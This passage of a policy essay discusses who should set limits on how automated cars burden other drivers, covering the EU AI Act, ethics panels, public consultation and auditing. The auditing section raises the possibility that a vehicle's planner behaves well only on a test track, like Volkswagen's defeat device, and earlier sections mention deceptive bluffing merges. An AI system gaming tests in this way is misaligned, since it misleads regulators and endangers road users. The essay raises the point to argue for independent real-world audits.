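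The gap-keeping car almost certainly passes the Act's test, because the driver behind sees a slow car and makes a sufficiently informed decision to follow it. The merging car is a closer case if it relies on a bluff, which is a deceptive technique, but lost time and a moment of fright are probably too minor to count as significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, which might help the lorry driver in the invented case, though seven hours a year is still a weak claim. A bluff likely to cause crashes would meet the threshold, but ordinary safety law would also forbid it.

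The ban in Article 5 may not apply to the car anyway. Under Article 2 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, only a few listed articles apply to high-risk AI systems in products that older EU laws already regulate, including type-approved motor vehicles, and Article 5 isn't one of them. An AI system is high-risk in this sense if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs approval from an outside body. Software that steers or brakes a car fits that description.

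The Act obliges the Commission to take into account the requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, when it writes future vehicle rules. The ban on manipulation is in a different chapter, so this obligation does not automatically extend to it.

On a plain reading, the ban doesn't cover the driving software in an approved car. It could still cover separate software, such as a server that sends target speeds to a fleet to save fuel. If the cars keep a safe distance whatever the server sends, its operator would find it hard to argue that the server is a safety component and so falls under the exception. A court might also read the exception more narrowly, reasoning that lawmakers can't have meant to let cars manipulate people. Neither manufacturers nor regulators should assume they know how a court would rule on these arguments.

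### Two expert panels and what became of their advice

Governments had already received advice that went further than these rules. A German ethics commission on automated driving published twenty rules in 2017. It put the protection of individuals above utilitarian calculations and said that people who create risks on the road must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. It also warned against reducing a person to a mere element in a network. The commission was discussing laws that would force people to use automated transport, but the warning also fits a driver whom a fleet operator delays to smooth everyone else's journey. In another rule, the commission called for an independent expert body to review guidance on how companies program the cars.

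In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission made twenty recommendations on automated vehicles, covering road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. They included auditing the vehicles' algorithms, distributing risk fairly among road users and involving the public.

Lawmakers adopted the advice selectively. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing people's lives by personal characteristics when a car can't avoid endangering someone. The EU's 2022 regulation contains nearly the same ban and also forbids ranking the lives of people outside the car below those of its occupants. These rules are good, but the situation they cover hardly ever happens. Lawmakers turned the panels' broader concerns, about who carries everyday risk and who reviews the programming, into general duties to show that a vehicle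 is safe. The EU's performance requirements contain nothing like the German commission's phrase about networks.

One likely reason is that a ban on weighing lives by age or sex is easy to write and costs manufacturers little, whereas a rule about everyday burdens needs a number that somebody has to defend.

### Whether these are political questions

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, argue that such numbers should be set through politics rather than moral philosophy. For them, a moral question is about what *I* should do, given that other people's interests matter in their own right, while a political question is about what *we* should do, given our shared aims and the means we have.

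Johannes Himmelreich asks whether someone late for a meeting may pay to override a car's safety features. Whether that person should pay is a moral question, but whether the law should let anyone do it is a political one, even if a single official thinks it through alone. By the same reasoning, a driver who lets somebody merge makes a moral choice, while an official who sets a limit on forced braking across a million cars makes a political one.

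Their argument has three main steps. First, an automated car is part of a transport system that people design for a purpose, not a moral agent, so asking what a good driver would do relies on a poor analogy. Second, societies regulate driving to achieve shared ends such as fewer deaths, and they punish drivers who break the law, even those who aren't wicked. Third, people disagree about morality, so if an engineer has to program "the ethical choice", nobody can say whose ethics to use, and a survey only shows what most people think.

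Britain's experience supports the last step. According to the Department for Transport's paper, the Law Commissions, which review the law in England, Wales and Scotland, consulted on three possible safety standards. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions recommended that Parliament make a minister responsible for publishing a standard, rather than trying to work out the correct one themselves.

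The engineer Noah Goodall argues that laws are too general to cover every situation, so cars need moral rules as well. In an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, a car that strictly obeys the law stops abruptly for a small branch because it isn't allowed to cross a double yellow line to go around it, and risks being hit from behind. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reply that judges regularly deal with unforeseen cases within the law, and that the legal defence of necessity already excuses breaking a rule to avoid a greater harm. This is a good answer for emergencies, but it doesn't help much with a merge that is legal but inconsiderate.

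Other philosophers doubt that politics settles disagreements any better than morality does. A vote can end an argument without showing who was right. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that political decisions need justifying, but they judge a decision by how well it serves the community's ultimate ends, which each community ranks for itself.

The invented case of the lorry driver shows how a political decision can be unfair. The other twenty drivers save more if the lorry driver is always late than if everyone takes turns, so if everyone voted in their own financial interest, the lorry driver would lose by twenty to one. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues could answer that most communities also count justice among their goals, and that anyone can still criticise a political decision on moral grounds. Both points are true, but they mean that the cap on individual burdens has to limit what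 the vote can decide. People should also set the cap before they know who will end up behind the gap.

The word "we" also needs care, because some road users, such as foreign lorry drivers, tourists and seventeen-year-olds with new licences, cannot vote for the government that runs the roads.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues are right about who should decide, since neither companies nor philosophers have the authority to rank a country's aims. They are less convincing about which reasons the decision-makers should consider. Legislators who set a cap still have to think about what each driver could reasonably be asked to bear, and that is a moral consideration even when legislators are the ones weighing it.

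### Which decision suits which body

Passengers have the weakest claim to set any of the limits, since other people bear the burden. They can reasonably choose how their own ride feels, within limits that someone else has set.

Manufacturers know the most about what their cars can do and can update a whole fleet overnight, but they also compete on journey times. Even a conscientious manufacturer can't control how delays from different companies' cars add up. If six companies each promise that their cars will delay nobody by more than ten seconds a trip, a commuter who ends up behind one car from each could lose a minute without any company breaking its promise. Only a body that monitors the whole road can limit the total delay, perhaps by restricting how many cars in a lane may leave long gaps at the same time.

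A road authority can do that, and already makes this kind of choice when it sets variable speed limits, as on I-24. It is well placed to decide which benefit each road needs. A busy commuter route may need capacity most, while a road past a school may need cleaner air. But road authorities have their own bias. Officials whose superiors judge them on average journey times may not notice one driver who is late every day.

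Vehicle regulators are the natural choice to decide which methods of influencing drivers to ban, because drivers should be able to expect the same conduct from automated cars everywhere. Before a car goes on sale, they can test whether it bluffs or speeds up while someone is overtaking it. Legislatures should set the principle behind the cap on individual burdens, since those burdens fall on people who haven't agreed to them. They could require that no group of drivers regularly ends up worse off, and leave a regulator to set the number of seconds and revise it.

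Consulting the public can improve all these decisions, but it can't replace them. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed more than 2,000 people in the UK and held two workshops about a self-driving city bus. Safety, legality and trust were the top priorities, and cost came last. Participants broadly supported several "ethical red lines", including that self-driving vehicles shouldn't take risks to save time or money and that they should protect all road users equally.

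The first red line would rule out a merge that depends on frightening somebody, and a fuel-saving gap that attracts dangerous cut-ins. Neither red line covers delay alone, and people asked about a bus may not have pictured themselves stuck behind it. Workshop participants strongly favoured always obeying the rules of the road, while survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to causing an injury. If a government had relied on only one of these results, its policy would have depended on which one it chose.

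More recent British research suggests that the public can answer questions about driving behaviour better than questions about numerical limits. In a study for the Department for Transport, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues held six workshops in three locations. Participants gave the "careful and competent" standard moderate support, and more once they understood that it meant better than average. But they found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and explained it by describing how people drive instead of citing statistics. Such participants could probably tell a regulator which manoeuvres feel like bullying, but would have more trouble choosing between a cap of eight seconds and one of twelve.

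Experts' views can't simply replace the public's. In the interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts wanted automated cars to influence human drivers cooperatively and to actively shape traffic rather than just react to it. UKERC's *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles A Multi-Method Study* found that the public's priorities for these vehicles differ from those of policy-makers and developers.

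### Dividing the work, and the case against it

The most promising arrangement gives each decision to the body that can best be held accountable for it. Public bodies would choose the aims, set the caps and ban certain methods. Companies would be free to design their cars as they like within those limits. Independent auditors would examine the data, including what happened to drivers behind the automated cars, and publish the results.

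Some of the necessary oversight system already exists. Britain's Act provides for annual fleet assessments, a regulator that monitors vehicles in use, and independent investigations. Regulation 185 will require manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles after sale. At a meeting in October 2026, the European Commission presented research on warning signs that such monitoring could use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor could try the same measure on drivers behind a gap-keeping car to see whether the car makes them follow dangerously closely.

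A strong objection to this division is that public rules are slow. According to NHTSA's notice, the UN working group had spent five years on its drafts, while a company can change its cars' driving style in an afternoon. Regulators could approve a company's processes instead of each version of its software. The Netherlands has proposed something similar for AI in vehicles, partly to avoid re-approving every update. But a company could then put a bolder driving style on the road without any outside check. A better compromise is to let most updates through and require companies to give notice of any change that makes other drivers brake or wait measurably more.

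Auditors may also have no courtesy weight to check, because some companies now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera image to steering. Japan has told the UN group that it is hard to see how such models reach their decisions or to find the cause of an accident. A cap on results can still apply to these models, because the seconds that the driver behind loses can be measured whatever software the car in front uses. This is a strong reason to cap the effects on other people rather than the values in the car's formula.

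Companies can also cheat. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. Outside researchers had found the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An automated vehicle's planner could similarly be programmed to behave well only on a test track. Auditors therefore need data from everyday traffic, and someone other than the audited company should choose and pay them. That data would include pictures and movements of people who never agreed to be recorded, so auditors also need limits on what they keep.

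A public cap can also leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. If the law allows ten seconds, a company may feel entitled to use all of it and tell anyone who complains that the government approved it. The rules should state that staying under the cap is no defence for careless driving or for using a method that regulators have barred.

The last objection is that these requirements are out of proportion. Nobody caps how much human drivers delay each other, and a wave-damping scheme that saves each driver 5 cents a morning can't pay for a large team of auditors. This is right for a handful of cars that keep ordinary gaps and whose operator publishes their purpose; traffic law is enough for them. The objection weakens as fleets grow, because one company's setting then affects more people than any human driver could. Regulators could increase the requirements with the size of the fleet.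 The operator of a small trial would only have to announce it, keep records and accept complaints. The cap and the outside audit would begin once the cars were common enough for the same people to meet them every day.
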